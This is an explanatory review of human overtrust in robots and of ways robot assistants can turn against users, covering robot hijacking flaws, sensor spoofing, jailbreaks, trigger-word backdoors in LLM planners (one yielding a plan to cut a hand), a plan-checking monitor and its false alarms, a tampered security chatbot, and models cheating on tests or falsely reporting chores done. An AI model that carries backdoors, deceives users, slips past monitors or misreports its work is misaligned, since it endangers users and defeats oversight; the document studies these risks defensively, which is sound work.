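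Researchers could measure deference by having people look for a package in an unfamiliar building and lose real money for opening the wrong door. Each person would choose a door, hear an adviser's recommendation and then choose again. The adviser would usually be right but would sometimes recommend a door that a visible sign showed to be wrong. Each group would get the same advice in one of six forms, with each form adding one feature to the last.

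| Form of the adviser | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Text on a tablet | Nothing, as this is the baseline |
| The same words from a loudspeaker | A voice |
| Live video of a motionless robot with that voice | A visible body |
| The same robot in the room, still motionless | Physical presence |
| The same robot, turning to look at the person and pointing | Gaze and gesture |
| The same robot, walking ahead to the door | Leading |

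The wording and the delays would have to be identical in all six. A later round could let a language model argue freely.

If people followed wrong advice equally often in every form, the danger would apply to AI advice in general. If the rate jumped between the video and the motionless robot in the room, presence would matter by itself. If it jumped only at the last step, guide robots would need special rules, but a talking robot on a kitchen counter might not. Researchers would also need to compare how often people followed right advice, because a body that only made people more likely to follow good directions would be an improvement.

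Such an experiment would have to be large. If 30% of people followed wrong advice from one form and 45% from the next, researchers would need about 160 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Testing all six forms would take nearly a thousand people, twelve times as many as met the robotic dog. Testing only the loudspeaker, the video and the motionless robot in the room would halve that number and still test whether presence matters.

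## How a robot assistant can come to act against its user

People follow robots often enough that it matters who or what decides what a robot tells them to do. An outsider might take over the robot, mislead its sensors or tamper with its AI model before delivery. Someone in the household might change its settings, or the model might misbehave without any interference. The evidence in this section is about compromised robots, and almost none of it measures whether people obeyed them.

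Most of the evidence that robots can be hijacked comes from laboratory demonstrations, in which researchers attack their own machine, and from flaws that researchers found in commercial robots. Such a flaw shows that an attack was possible, not that anyone carried one out. Reports of harm to owners are much rarer. In 2024, ABC News in Australia reported that hackers had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. In *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) reviewed 89 security studies and knew of no major public attack on humanoids.

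The survey by Surve and colleagues sorts 39 attacks and 35 defences into seven layers. The lowest covers motors and power, the middle ones cover sensing, communication and planning, and the highest is the "social interface", through which a robot talks and gestures to people. Surve and colleagues classify human trust under this top layer and list its manipulation as an attack in its own right. Their evidence is the treasure hunt with iCub and the favours that Pepper asked for in Ghent, which show what an attacker could do with a robot's voice but not how the attacker would gain control of it. The survey also found that security research had neglected this layer and that few defences for it had been tested.

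Surve and colleagues rank the attacks by multiplying each one's likelihood by its impact. They also score whole robots on their defences, and the humanoids Pepper, Unitree's G1 and Digit scored between 39.9% and 79.5%. These scores may be useful for comparing robots, but they don't reliably predict how often break-ins will happen, because the likelihoods rest partly on expert judgement and researchers had demonstrated many of the attacks only on drones, cars or factory arms.

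### Taking over the robot or its maker's servers

Hijacking is the best-documented way a robot assistant can come to act against its user, because researchers have repeatedly hijacked robots that anyone can buy. On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published *UniBLEed*, which describes how he used Bluetooth to gain full control of the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the official record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, rates the flaw as high severity. An attacker had to be near the robot but didn't need to enter a password or pair with it.

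According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the attack gave the attacker control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. An attacker could therefore have made the robot speak as well as walk. Laflamme says a hijacked G1 could pass the attack on to any other G1 in range, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that he also found a second way in through the local network.

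Part of the fault was in Unitree's cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree fixed this in July, before Laflamme published. On 1 September it released new firmware that reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme has not checked this himself.

Unitree had a similar problem a year earlier. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2025. It affected two of the company's robot dogs and two of its humanoids, including the G1. This flaw also gave attackers complete control, and an attack could spread from one robot to another.

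An attacker who goes through the maker's servers can work from anywhere and reach many robots at once. Fortune (2026) reports that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his own DJI vacuum with a game controller and found that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch through their cameras, switch on their microphones and draw floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and Semafor's *Robot vacuum hack exposes live video from 7,000 customers* (2026) says DJI has reportedly fixed it.

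Shark's vacuums had a comparable weakness. A researcher found that a digital certificate from one vacuum could command others in the same region, and he used it to control a second vacuum he had bought. Over 24 hours, he saw about 674,000 vacuums on the network send the kind of reply associated with the command feature, but this doesn't mean anyone hacked them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Shark fixed its servers in July 2026 and that there is no public evidence of criminal use.

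A hijacked vacuum is mostly useful for spying, but a hijacked talking companion can also give advice that its user may follow. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, again with Azdoufal, into a small companion robot called Eiliko. He could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the maker's whole active fleet, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children. The service had also inferred people's personalities from what they said. It described one woman as isolated and as someone who "has difficulty trusting family members", which a con artist could use to manipulate her.

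A reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. The robot told the reporter, "Your secrets are safe with me", and within minutes Azdoufal had the full transcript. He then remotely changed the robot's memory and the way its language model responded. TechSpot reports that the robot began calling the reporter Martha and made up a car crash that had killed both parents. It also argued that the Earth is flat, and when told that a teacher disagreed, it replied that the teacher was wrong and that it had verified the fact itself.

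Some safeguards still worked. The robot warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car and avoided answering whether vaccines cause autism. In a later test, however, it gave sexually explicit, coercive commands.

This is strong evidence that an outsider could make a commercially available robot lie to its owner. But the reporter knew about the test. Azdoufal also altered only that one robot, so his claim that an attacker could change the whole fleet at once is untested. Energize Lab would not answer questions about the findings.

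Owners may not notice that someone has taken over their robot. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a flaw that would have let an attacker drive a small home robot, film a family and speak to them without any sign that something was wrong. Even an operator who notices may be unable to stop the attacker. INCIBE's advisory on the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, describes a flaw that would let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. The advisory reported no fix for this flaw.

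Flaws of this kind are common. On 2 December 2026, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives these figures for the 255 records specific to robots:

| Finding | Records |
|---|---|
| Attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 (65.5%) |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 (49.8%) |
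| Could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 (31.8%) |

In the database, 90% of records for AI software had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with half of those for robots. Half is still a poor record for machines that move around people, even though the database reflects what researchers chose to examine and a maker may have fixed a flaw without leaving public evidence.

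### Misleading what the robot hears and sees

An attacker can also feed a robot false input without changing its software. In their survey, Surve and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers sent voice assistants commands by ultrasound, which people can't hear, or by laser through a closed window. Another team hid commands in music that sounded normal to people. Printed patterns have stopped camera software from detecting a person. These were laboratory demonstrations, mostly on smart speakers and standalone cameras or sensors, and Surve and colleagues infer that humanoids with similar parts would be vulnerable.

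False sensor input can lead a robot to give false advice. If someone tricks a guide robot's sensors into missing an obstacle, its planner may choose the blocked corridor, and the robot will then recommend that route to its user. The robot counts as hijacked even though nobody broke into it, and inspecting its software afterwards might reveal nothing unusual.

People can also talk a robot that runs on a language model out of its safety rules, which security researchers call jailbreaking. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier projects that did this, including on physical robots. Ordinary users will try it too. In *Can you be my mum?*, Abbo, Desideri and colleagues (2025) asked 21 students to talk a home robot into breaking its rules. The students tried arguments, emotional appeals, insults and role-play, though a hidden person controlled the robot's answers.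 Jailbreaking threatens the user mainly when somebody else, such as a visitor, does it.

### Tampering before delivery

The user has even less chance of noticing an attack that took place before the robot arrived. Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University demonstrated this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears.

One backdoor attack targeted the robot's planner, the language model that turns a request into steps. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the example of asking a kitchen robot to slice an apple. The planner normally has the robot find the apple, put it on the cutting board, find the knife, pick it up and cut the apple. With the backdoor in place, adding one nonsense word to the request made the plan end with cutting a person's hand.

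Researchers put backdoors with two trigger words each into robot planners built on seven small open models. The attack succeeded 97.3% to 100% of the time when a trigger was present, and the planners behaved normally at least 99.4% of the time when it was absent. In a simulator test of six household tasks, using planners built on five of the models, those with backdoors completed slightly more tasks on average than the clean ones. A buyer could therefore try out such a robot for a month without using a trigger word and have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

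The researchers then ran a harmful plan on a real robot arm, using a toy knife and a toy hand. The test showed that a robot could carry out the steps, but it put nobody in danger. No such attack on a household is known.

The attacker would need to supply the data used to adapt the planner to its job, or have access to that training, and later get the trigger into a request. This is harder than attacking a nearby robot over Bluetooth, but it requires no access to the robot or the large general model behind it, so a contractor who supplies training data could be in a position to do it. The models in the experiment had at most about eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. That is small by current standards, so the success rates may not carry over to the largest models.

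Surve and colleagues describe a backdoor in a robot arm that was triggered by ordinary objects in front of its camera rather than by a strange word. Someone could also tamper with the rest of a robot's software. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) states that all of Unitree's products on sale in February 2026 appeared liable to accept altered software updates, although there was no public method then for getting such an update onto a robot.

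### A second model that checks the plan

In *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), the Binghamton group also built a defence in which a second language model judged the robot's plan and stopped it if a step looked harmful. This is difficult because steps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several other chores, and much later serve coffee in that cup.

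To deal with this, PROTEA first removes objects that play no part in the plan. The judge then checks the plan one step at a time, while the system records what has happened to each remaining object. For comparison, the researchers also showed the judge the whole plan at once.

They tested both methods on household plans, some of which they had altered to include harmful behaviour, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The table gives results for the three stronger judges. The false-alarm columns are calculated from the published precision (the share of alarms that were justified) and recall (the share of harmful plans the judge caught).

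| Judge | Harmful plans caught: whole plan | Harmful plans caught: PROTEA | False alarms per 100 harmful plans: whole plan | False alarms per 100 harmful plans: PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 10 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 3 | 28 |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 7 | 43 |

With these judges, the more elaborate method did not catch more harmful plans, and it raised many more false alarms. Checking one step at a time led the models to flag ordinary actions, such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. The method did help three weaker judges, which had caught only 50.7% to 78.7% of harmful plans when reading the whole plan at once. The loss of important items, such as keys or a phone, was the hardest kind of harm to detect, probably because throwing something away is usually harmless.

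False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home, where almost every plan is harmless. If a robot makes 50 plans a day and the judge wrongly stops 2% of them, the owner gets one false alarm a day and may never get a real one. Many owners would turn the judge off. Newer models would probably do better than these models from 2024 and 2025.

Altaweel and colleagues tested the defence on harmful steps they had designed themselves, not on plans from their backdoored planner. The defence depends on a trustworthy judge with an accurate description of the room. A hijacker with full control of the robot could bypass it. Because the defence checks what the robot is about to do, not what it says, it wouldn't stop the robot from telling someone to take the wrong pill.

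### Someone in the household

A relative who set up the robot's app or knows the password can change a medication schedule or the robot's memory without exploiting a security flaw. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Some viewers of the medication video suspected somebody had changed the robot's settings, but that shows only that people find it plausible.

It can also be unclear whether such a robot is hijacked. A daughter who manages her father's medicines with his agreement has a right to edit the schedule, but not to change it to keep him drowsy. The robot's records will look much the same in both cases. The fixes that Unitree, DJI and Shark made would not help him, because her login is valid. She may not have to change much. In the Eiliko test, altering the robot's memory and responses was enough to make it lie, although Azdoufal got in through a flaw rather than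 the owner's account.

### Models that misbehave without an attacker

AI toys provide the most direct evidence that physical products can behave badly without anyone attacking them. In November 2026, the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund published tests of seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous items. One, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on, so a short test in a shop might not reveal the problem. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews products for families, judged 27% of the AI toy responses it tested inappropriate for children, even though every toy had safeguards.

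These toys are only weak evidence of misalignment. A toy panda that tells a child where the knives are is doing something its maker doesn't want, but nothing suggests that it is pursuing an aim of its own. It is more like a product whose filter failed. In the humanoid survey's hypothetical example of a robot pursuing the wrong goal, a household robot rewarded for staying active near its charging dock might spin in place there instead of doing the chores.

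Concern about misaligned robots therefore comes mostly from the general language models that could control them. These models can already plan household tasks, though not reliably. Al Nahian and colleagues found that their planners without backdoors had average success rates of 37.4% to 68.8% across the six simulated tasks, depending on the model. Even the best planner failed almost a third of the time, so it isn't ready to look after anyone alone, though larger models would probably do better. But a robot that relies on a general model could acquire the model's bad behavior as well as its skills.

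One such habit is cheating. Language models that write software sometimes make their code pass the tests without solving the problem. Surve and colleagues mention an older example from a racing game, in which a program kept hitting bonus targets instead of finishing the race. This evidence comes from software tasks, so it doesn't show how often a home robot would deceive its owner. Household chores may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than programming, or they may offer more, because a robot's work is often harder to check than a program.

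Even a low rate of cheating would matter. If a robot did 20 chores a day and cheated on 1% of them, it would cheat more than once a week on average. It might report that it had checked the stove or put out the evening's pills when it hadn't. To find out whether this happens, researchers could give a robot chores it can't finish, ask it whether they are done, and compare its answers with a recording of the room.

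## How much a trusting user adds to the harm

How much a trusting user adds to the harm depends on what the attacker wants and how often a warier user would have noticed and refused. A hijacker can film a bedroom through a robot vacuum whether or not the owner trusts it, but a hijacker who uses a robot to hand the owner the wrong pill needs the owner to agree to take it.

Researchers have studied both overtrust and compromised systems, but seldom in the same experiment. They have tested people with a tampered chatbot and with simulated vehicles under attack, and have separately tested how well people catch accidental errors by AI systems. No controlled experiment appears to have had a hijacked or misaligned robot give harmful advice to its own user at home.

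### What the user supplies

An attacker may need a robot's user to supply access, information or action, or simply to fail to step in.

The robots at the dormitory and in Ghent needed people to open doors. A home robot is already inside, so it is more likely to need its user to give it a bank login or the key to the medicine cabinet.

A robot can't overhear information that nobody says aloud, so it has to ask for it. *Power of Words* (2025) reports that people disclosed significantly more to a chatbot designed to extract private information, yet rated it empathetic and trustworthy. One of its tactics was social pressure, such as claiming that most users share their full budget to get the best financial advice. The study didn't involve a robot, but people have little reason to report a machine that questions them if they like it, whatever its form.

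Users can also act for the robot. Some robots can't open a childproof bottle, and none can sign a bank form, but they can ask a user to do it. An attacker can exploit the user's authority too. If an employee turns off a firewall because a robot suggested it, the change comes from an authorised account, and intrusion-detection software may not flag it.

A user's failure to step in is the hardest contribution to judge, because stepping in can also be a mistake. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, put 38 people in a simulated self-driving car and gave them a word puzzle to do on the motorway. While the car was overtaking another, the driver's touchscreen showed their name and a demand for £200 in Bitcoin. Of the 33 drivers with usable data, nine took over and 24 let the car drive on. Those who let it drive on reported more trust in the car than those who took over.

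The attack had not affected the driving, and one person who took over crashed within seconds, so leaving the car alone turned out to be safer. The drivers couldn't have known that, because they couldn't tell from a ransom note on the screen whether the attacker could also control the steering.

### Harms that need no help

Some harms require nothing from the user. In *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) replaced a small companion robot's instructions over the local network in under two seconds, without a password. They describe two ways an attacker could use this in a care home, though they tested neither. The attacker could spy on residents through the robot's camera and microphone, or have the robot talk a trusting resident into doing something harmful. The spying would work whether or not residents trusted the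 robot, but the persuasion would depend almost entirely on that trust.

Surve and colleagues cite a study that showed an attacker could spy on a home by making consumer telepresence robots, essentially video-call screens on wheels, stream live video.

Physical injury may not need trust either. The backdoored kitchen planner that DeGeurin described would have a robot cut someone's hand, and the victim would only have to be within reach. *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026) also reported the Binghamton group's concern about robots that injure people. If such attacks are the main danger, user trust is secondary, and makers should focus on securing the robot.

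Trust still affects how exposed people are. An owner who doubted the robot might have kept it out of the bedroom or switched it off at night. But that is a decision about whether to have a robot around at all, and someone who relies on one to get out of bed can't easily choose to go without it.

### The two-barrier calculation

For a harm that does need the user, two barriers have to give way. The machine's safeguards must fail, and the user must go along:

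probability of harm = probability that safeguards fail × probability that the user goes along

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot's safeguards fail in 1% of cases. A user who catches 80% of the resulting bad instructions is harmed in 1% × 0.2 = 0.2% of cases, while a more trusting user who catches only 5% is harmed in 1% × 0.95 = 0.95% of cases. The same robot is therefore nearly five times as likely to harm the more trusting user.

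That ratio shrinks if the attacker can sometimes succeed without the user. The table keeps the 0.01 fixed and varies how often a compromised robot can do the harm by itself.

| Robot can do the harm alone | User catches 80% | User catches 5% | How many times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.2% | 0.95% | 4.75 |
| Half the time | 0.6% | 0.975% | 1.6 |
| Always | 1% | 1% | 1 |

If the maker improves the safeguards tenfold, so that they fail with probability 0.001, the trusting user's risk in the top row drops to 0.095%, less than half the careful user's risk with the original robot. A maker that can make this improvement should do so before trying to change its customers' habits.

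But the formula treats the user's catch rate as fixed, and it probably isn't. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 simulated work emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. People get worse at spotting things they seldom see, so users tend to become less watchful as machines get safer.

Suppose the tenfold improvement in safeguards made the careful user relax and catch only 40% of bad instructions instead of 80%. The risk would then be 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.06%, so it would have fallen by a factor of just over three instead of ten. Even if that user stopped checking altogether, the risk would be 0.1%, half of what it was before the safeguards improved. Better safeguards are therefore still worth having, though they should be expected to reduce risk by less if users relax.

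Asking other people in the household may not make up for the user's lost vigilance. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an image-labelling task in which individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one. Combining several people's answers didn't reduce the miss rate, because most of them tended to miss the same kind of target.

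### A chatbot that turned bad

The most direct evidence on how many attacks users catch comes from *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, the October 2025 study of a compromised chatbot. Brandon Lit and colleagues at two Canadian universities tested whether users would act as a last line of defence after someone had tampered with the model.

The study's 15 participants knew Windows but weren't security professionals, and believed they were testing a new chatbot. They imagined that an employer had sent them an unconfigured laptop. With the chatbot's help, they chose a password and configured the firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and screen lock. They did this on a working copy of Windows, so the researchers could compare what participants said with what they had done.

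The chatbot mostly gave sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice and justify it. It recommended passwords of three or four letters and told people to run several antivirus programs at once, which can make them interfere with each other. It also advised opening two risky firewall ports, leaving the disk unencrypted and turning off the screen lock. The order of the tasks varied, so different people got bad advice on different topics.

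Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. By those counts, people followed bad advice in 20 of 30 tasks, but elsewhere the paper gives 16 and doesn't explain the difference. Either way, users stopped fewer than half of the attacks. With these rates of following bad advice, the earlier calculation gives a risk between 0.53% and 0.67%, roughly midway between the careful user's risk and the trusting user's.

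People distrusted the tampered chatbot in 17 of 28 recorded ratings, compared with 8 of 42 for the untampered one. But four people gave the tampered chatbot very low ratings and still completed a task its way. One opened the two ports on its advice, yet wrote that they wouldn't trust a chatbot to help an average person set up a computer securely. Another had never configured a firewall and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Nobody reported suspecting that the researchers had deceived them.

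Doubt therefore did little to protect people who had no alternative in mind. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with 150 people, likewise concluded that recognising a chatbot's manipulation and resisting it are separate outcomes. A robot's owner could find its advice odd and still take a pill it recommends.

Knowing a little about the subject helped more. Most people rejected the advice to turn off the screen lock, since they could picture someone walking up to the laptop. The antivirus advice fooled more people because two layers of protection sound better than one.

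Participants also tended to judge the chatbot by whether its directions worked, so they were more inclined to believe its advice about changing a setting if it had correctly told them where to find it. One man's trust rating rose after the chatbot told him to disable the screen lock, apparently because it had directed him to the right menu. A hijacker could exploit the same habit in a home, where people may trust a robot to pick the right bottle because it always finds the right cupboard.

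Several features of the experiment probably increased compliance. Participants knew the researchers were observing them, and they couldn't check anything online. The written tasks told them to act on the chatbot's advice. The laptop was imaginary, so a weak password would not harm them. Still, an employer might give its staff similar instructions, and somebody alone with a care robot may also have nowhere else to check. With only 15 participants, the exact rate is very uncertain, but the study is good evidence that users are an unreliable defence on subjects they don't understand.

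### People who were looking for trouble

Users can do much better at catching attacks when this is part of their job, they know what to look for, and they have something to compare the machine with. In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018), each operator supervised several simulated drones and used their own judgement of where a drone was to catch false satellite-navigation signals. Operators detected more than 80% of the hijackings in 65% of sessions. However, 17% of participants lost at least one drone because they misjudged whether it had been hacked.

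In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested 32 air-force officers operating an unmanned ground vehicle with an automatic attack alarm. When the alarm missed an attack, the officers grew suspicious and looked for more information, but the researchers still classed 21.9% of their responses as over-reliance and 17.2% as less desirable. When the alarm was false, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable. More suspicious officers also tended to respond more slowly and less well, though this may be because the harder situations made everyone more suspicious.

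A person whose robot has worked well all year is in a weaker position than either group, because nobody has told them to expect an attack. Studies of accidental AI errors give some idea of how such a person might do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent doing programming tasks. They were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that produced no visible error. Many checked the work with generic tests that couldn't have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it.

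People may be least helpful on the questions where a machine most needs correcting. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. People who saw the model's answers adopted the incorrect ones more than half the time.

### Random errors and chosen ones

A user's record of catching a robot's accidental mistakes will probably overstate how well they would do against an attacker. Accidental mistakes include both easy and hard ones to spot, but an attacker can choose the hard ones.

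The careful user from the earlier calculation catches 80% of bad instructions. Most of those are obvious, such as putting the soap in the fridge, and the 20% she misses involve medicines whose names she can't tell apart. An attacker who knows this will lie only about the medicines. Her catch rate then drops to nearly zero and her risk rises from 0.2% to almost 1%, although she trusts the robot as much as before. In the chatbot study, the equivalent choice would have been to lie about antivirus software and give honest advice about screen locks.

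Attackers can also make a system behave well at first so that users are less likely to suspect it later. The tampered chatbot behaved well for three tasks, and the robot in the treasure hunt gave correct clues before it proposed a gamble.

An attacker can also choose when to attack. A robot might give its owner a thousand harmless reminders, then a false one on an evening when she is tired and the pharmacy has closed. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* discusses such attacks in theory. An adversary may manage only a few attacks, and so would time them strategically. It could also corrupt a system's recommendations without changing its displayed reliability, so a user who checked the display would see no sign of the attack. Or it could spread its attacks out to make people doubt a sound system, which could be as deadly as excessive trust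 if the system is a robot that guides people out of fires.

An attacker's biggest advantage may be choosing whom to target, because people differ so much. Three of the 15 chatbot users followed none of the bad advice, and an attacker could avoid people like them. The stored Eiliko conversations made this easy. TechSpot reports that Azdoufal searched them for "suicide" and found passages in which users asked about death. If an attacker can find the most vulnerable people in a fleet by searching their conversations, average compliance in an experiment is a poor guide to the risk they face.

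Most experiments with physical robots don't capture these advantages. The office fire, the faulty robot in the Hertfordshire house and the robotic dog all involved staged mistakes, which the researchers presented as ordinary failures. In the dormitory and Ghent studies, a researcher played the attacker, but the robot had no history with the people it approached. The treasure hunt and the tampered chatbot come closest, because the machine was useful to people before it was used against them. Even in those studies, every participant faced the same script, and nobody picked out the people most likely to give in.

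### One flaw in a whole fleet

The same 1% annual risk per robot can mean scattered failures or one mass failure. If 68,000 robots, the size of the Eiliko fleet, each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, about 680 would fail, at different times and in different ways. If they all shared one flaw that had a 1% chance of being exploited that year, the average would still be 680, but there would be a 99% chance that no robots were compromised and a 1% chance that all 68,000 were compromised at once.

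Suppose the hijacker then gave every owner the same harmful instruction. If owners caught 80% of such instructions, 13,600 people would follow it. If they caught 5%, 64,600 would. Nobody has attempted anything like this, and a server that can open many robots' cameras can't necessarily change what the robots say. Azdoufal altered the speech of only one Eiliko. A misaligned model could have the same effect without an attacker if every robot ran the same version.

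An attack on everybody would be hard to hide, though. Even with a 5% catch rate, 3,400 owners would notice something wrong, and the first few complaints might be enough for the maker to shut the service down. A patient attacker therefore has a reason to target only a handful of people. If 20 victims each have a 5% chance of catching the lie, there is a 36% chance that none of them does. If each has an 80% chance, the chance that all of them miss it is practically zero. So a wary user also protects other owners, if she reports what she notices. The chatbot study is discouraging about such reporting, because people who thought the advice was bad put it down to a mediocre chatbot.

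### No documented victim

No public report appears to describe a compromised robot harming someone because that person trusted it. The altered Eiliko comes closest, but the reporter knew about the test and nobody was hurt. The hackers who shouted abuse through robot vacuums harmed people without relying on their trust.

This record supports putting security engineering first, since the known incidents mostly involve exposed cameras, microphones and accounts. It is weaker evidence about the future, because robot vacuums don't advise their owners and talking companions that run on language models are still new to most homes. Harm through trust would also be harder to notice than a robot shouting abuse, since someone who takes a pill an hour early because a robot told them to may never learn that the robot misled them.

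## Whether explanations, confidence displays and warnings help

Users might catch more bad instructions if a robot explained where its information came from, showed how reliable it is, or interrupted someone who seems to be relying on it too much. Nearly all the tests of these ideas involve machines that make unintentional mistakes, so they are evidence about overtrust and not about compromised robots. Most of the tests also took place on a screen.

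### The case for calibrating trust by design

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard argue that designers should help people form an accurate picture of a robot. They want people to have a chance to learn how a robot can fail, and robots to explain their behaviour in terms people can understand. For example, a self-driving car could warn its driver that it may handle an upcoming left turn badly and suggest that the driver take over. They also advise designers, at least in some cases, to leave out features that make a robot seem human, because these create a false sense of familiarity.

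This advice fits their account of overtrust as a misjudged risk, since correcting the estimate should change the decision. The woman with the pills, for example, would phone the pharmacist if she knew how often her robot was wrong. Accurate information also wouldn't put her off a robot that was as reliable as she thought, whereas a general warning to be careful might.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes a way of doing this called capability onboarding, in which new owners experience a robot's limits in structured sessions before they use it unsupervised. But what they learn can go out of date, because an update may improve the robot, or its hardware may wear out while its owner grows more confident. The paper argues that the most important case is overtrust that builds up over many routine handovers, which a single-session experiment can't detect.

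An explanation, confidence display or warning calibrates trust only if it widens the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. If both rates fall by the same amount, people have only become warier, which protects them from a bad robot but makes a good one less useful.

### A robot that explained its schedule

Wang and colleagues made four versions of their medication video, and each of the 176 viewers saw one. In two versions, the robot gave the time without clarification when the user questioned it. In the other two, it gave a detailed explanation with system records. The robot mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account, and said the latest schedule put the afternoon dose at 4 PM.

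The explanation changed what viewers thought had caused the discrepancy. Among those who heard it, 35% thought the most likely reason was that somebody else had changed the robot's information, compared with 5% of those who didn't. Viewers who heard it were also less likely to attribute the discrepancy to the user, for instance to a faulty memory (22%, compared with 50%).

The explanation had less effect on what viewers said they would do. Ten viewers made no choice either time. Of the other 166, 113 (68%) followed the robot. The rate was 61 of 83 (73%) without the explanation and 52 of 83 (63%) with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

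That doesn't show the explanation had no effect. With 83 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 25-point fall in following to a 3-point rise. If the effect was really about 11 points, Wang's team would have needed nearly 300 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it.

Viewers' suspicions are some evidence that the effect was real. Of those who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot's advice, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought somebody had changed its information. If viewers with the same suspicion had followed the advice at the same rate in both groups, the shift in suspicions would have lowered following by about 15 points. The actual drop across all viewers was 10 points. However, viewers chose a time before they gave their reasons, so some may have picked a reason to fit their choice.

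Wang and colleagues see overtrust in the 12 people who suspected that somebody had changed the information but followed it anyway. That seems fair, since the changes people suspected included a child altering the settings while playing. It is harder to say that the others who followed it were wrong. They had only a fictional user's memory to go on, not their own, and people do forget when their medicine is due. Taking a dose an hour early is also harmless with many medicines.

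The sensible response would have been to check the label or call a pharmacist, but the listed answers were to take the medicine at 4, take it at 5, not take it, or "other". At home, with the box in reach, more people might have checked. The explanation could then have been more useful than these results suggest, because it gave people a reason to check and a relative to ask.

### Reasons to follow a robot out of a building

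Explanations can also make a robot more persuasive. Nayyar and colleagues tested this in a simulated office, where a robot led each participant to a meeting room but took an unnecessary figure-of-eight detour around some cubicles. In the emergency that followed, an animated crowd ran one way and the robot pointed the other. The robot showed each participant one of four messages, with about 60 people seeing each message.

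| Message from the robot | People who followed it |
|---|---|
| No message (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| "Would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The reason "because I am a robot" gave people no new information, since they could already see it was a robot. Nayyar's team borrowed the idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found in the 1970s that people were more likely to grant a request that came with an empty reason. Here the empty reason made no significant difference. The most persuasive message was the claim about the closest exit, which made people follow twice as often as a bare invitation did, even though the two exits were the same distance away.

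Neither exit was better, so following the robot wasn't a mistake, and the experiment shows only that explanations increased compliance. But people couldn't tell whether the robot's claim was true, so a false claim about a dangerous exit would probably have persuaded at least as many of them. Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations "may cause people to trust robots too much".

In a second experiment with 116 people, a longer message described the robot's knowledge of the building and the camera it used to find an unblocked exit. This message persuaded no more people than the short one, and those who received it took about seven seconds longer to get out.

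The team postponed its plan to repeat these tests with a physical robot because of the pandemic. When Nayyar and colleagues later staged an emergency in a real building, 95% of people followed the robot to a less familiar exit. An explanation could hardly increase compliance that high. It would be more useful to test whether an explanation could get people to stop following a robot that was leading them the wrong way.

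*AI Watchdog* cites research that may show when explanations help. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. A household can check fairly easily who edited a medication schedule, but someone in a burning building would have to walk to both exits to check which is closer.
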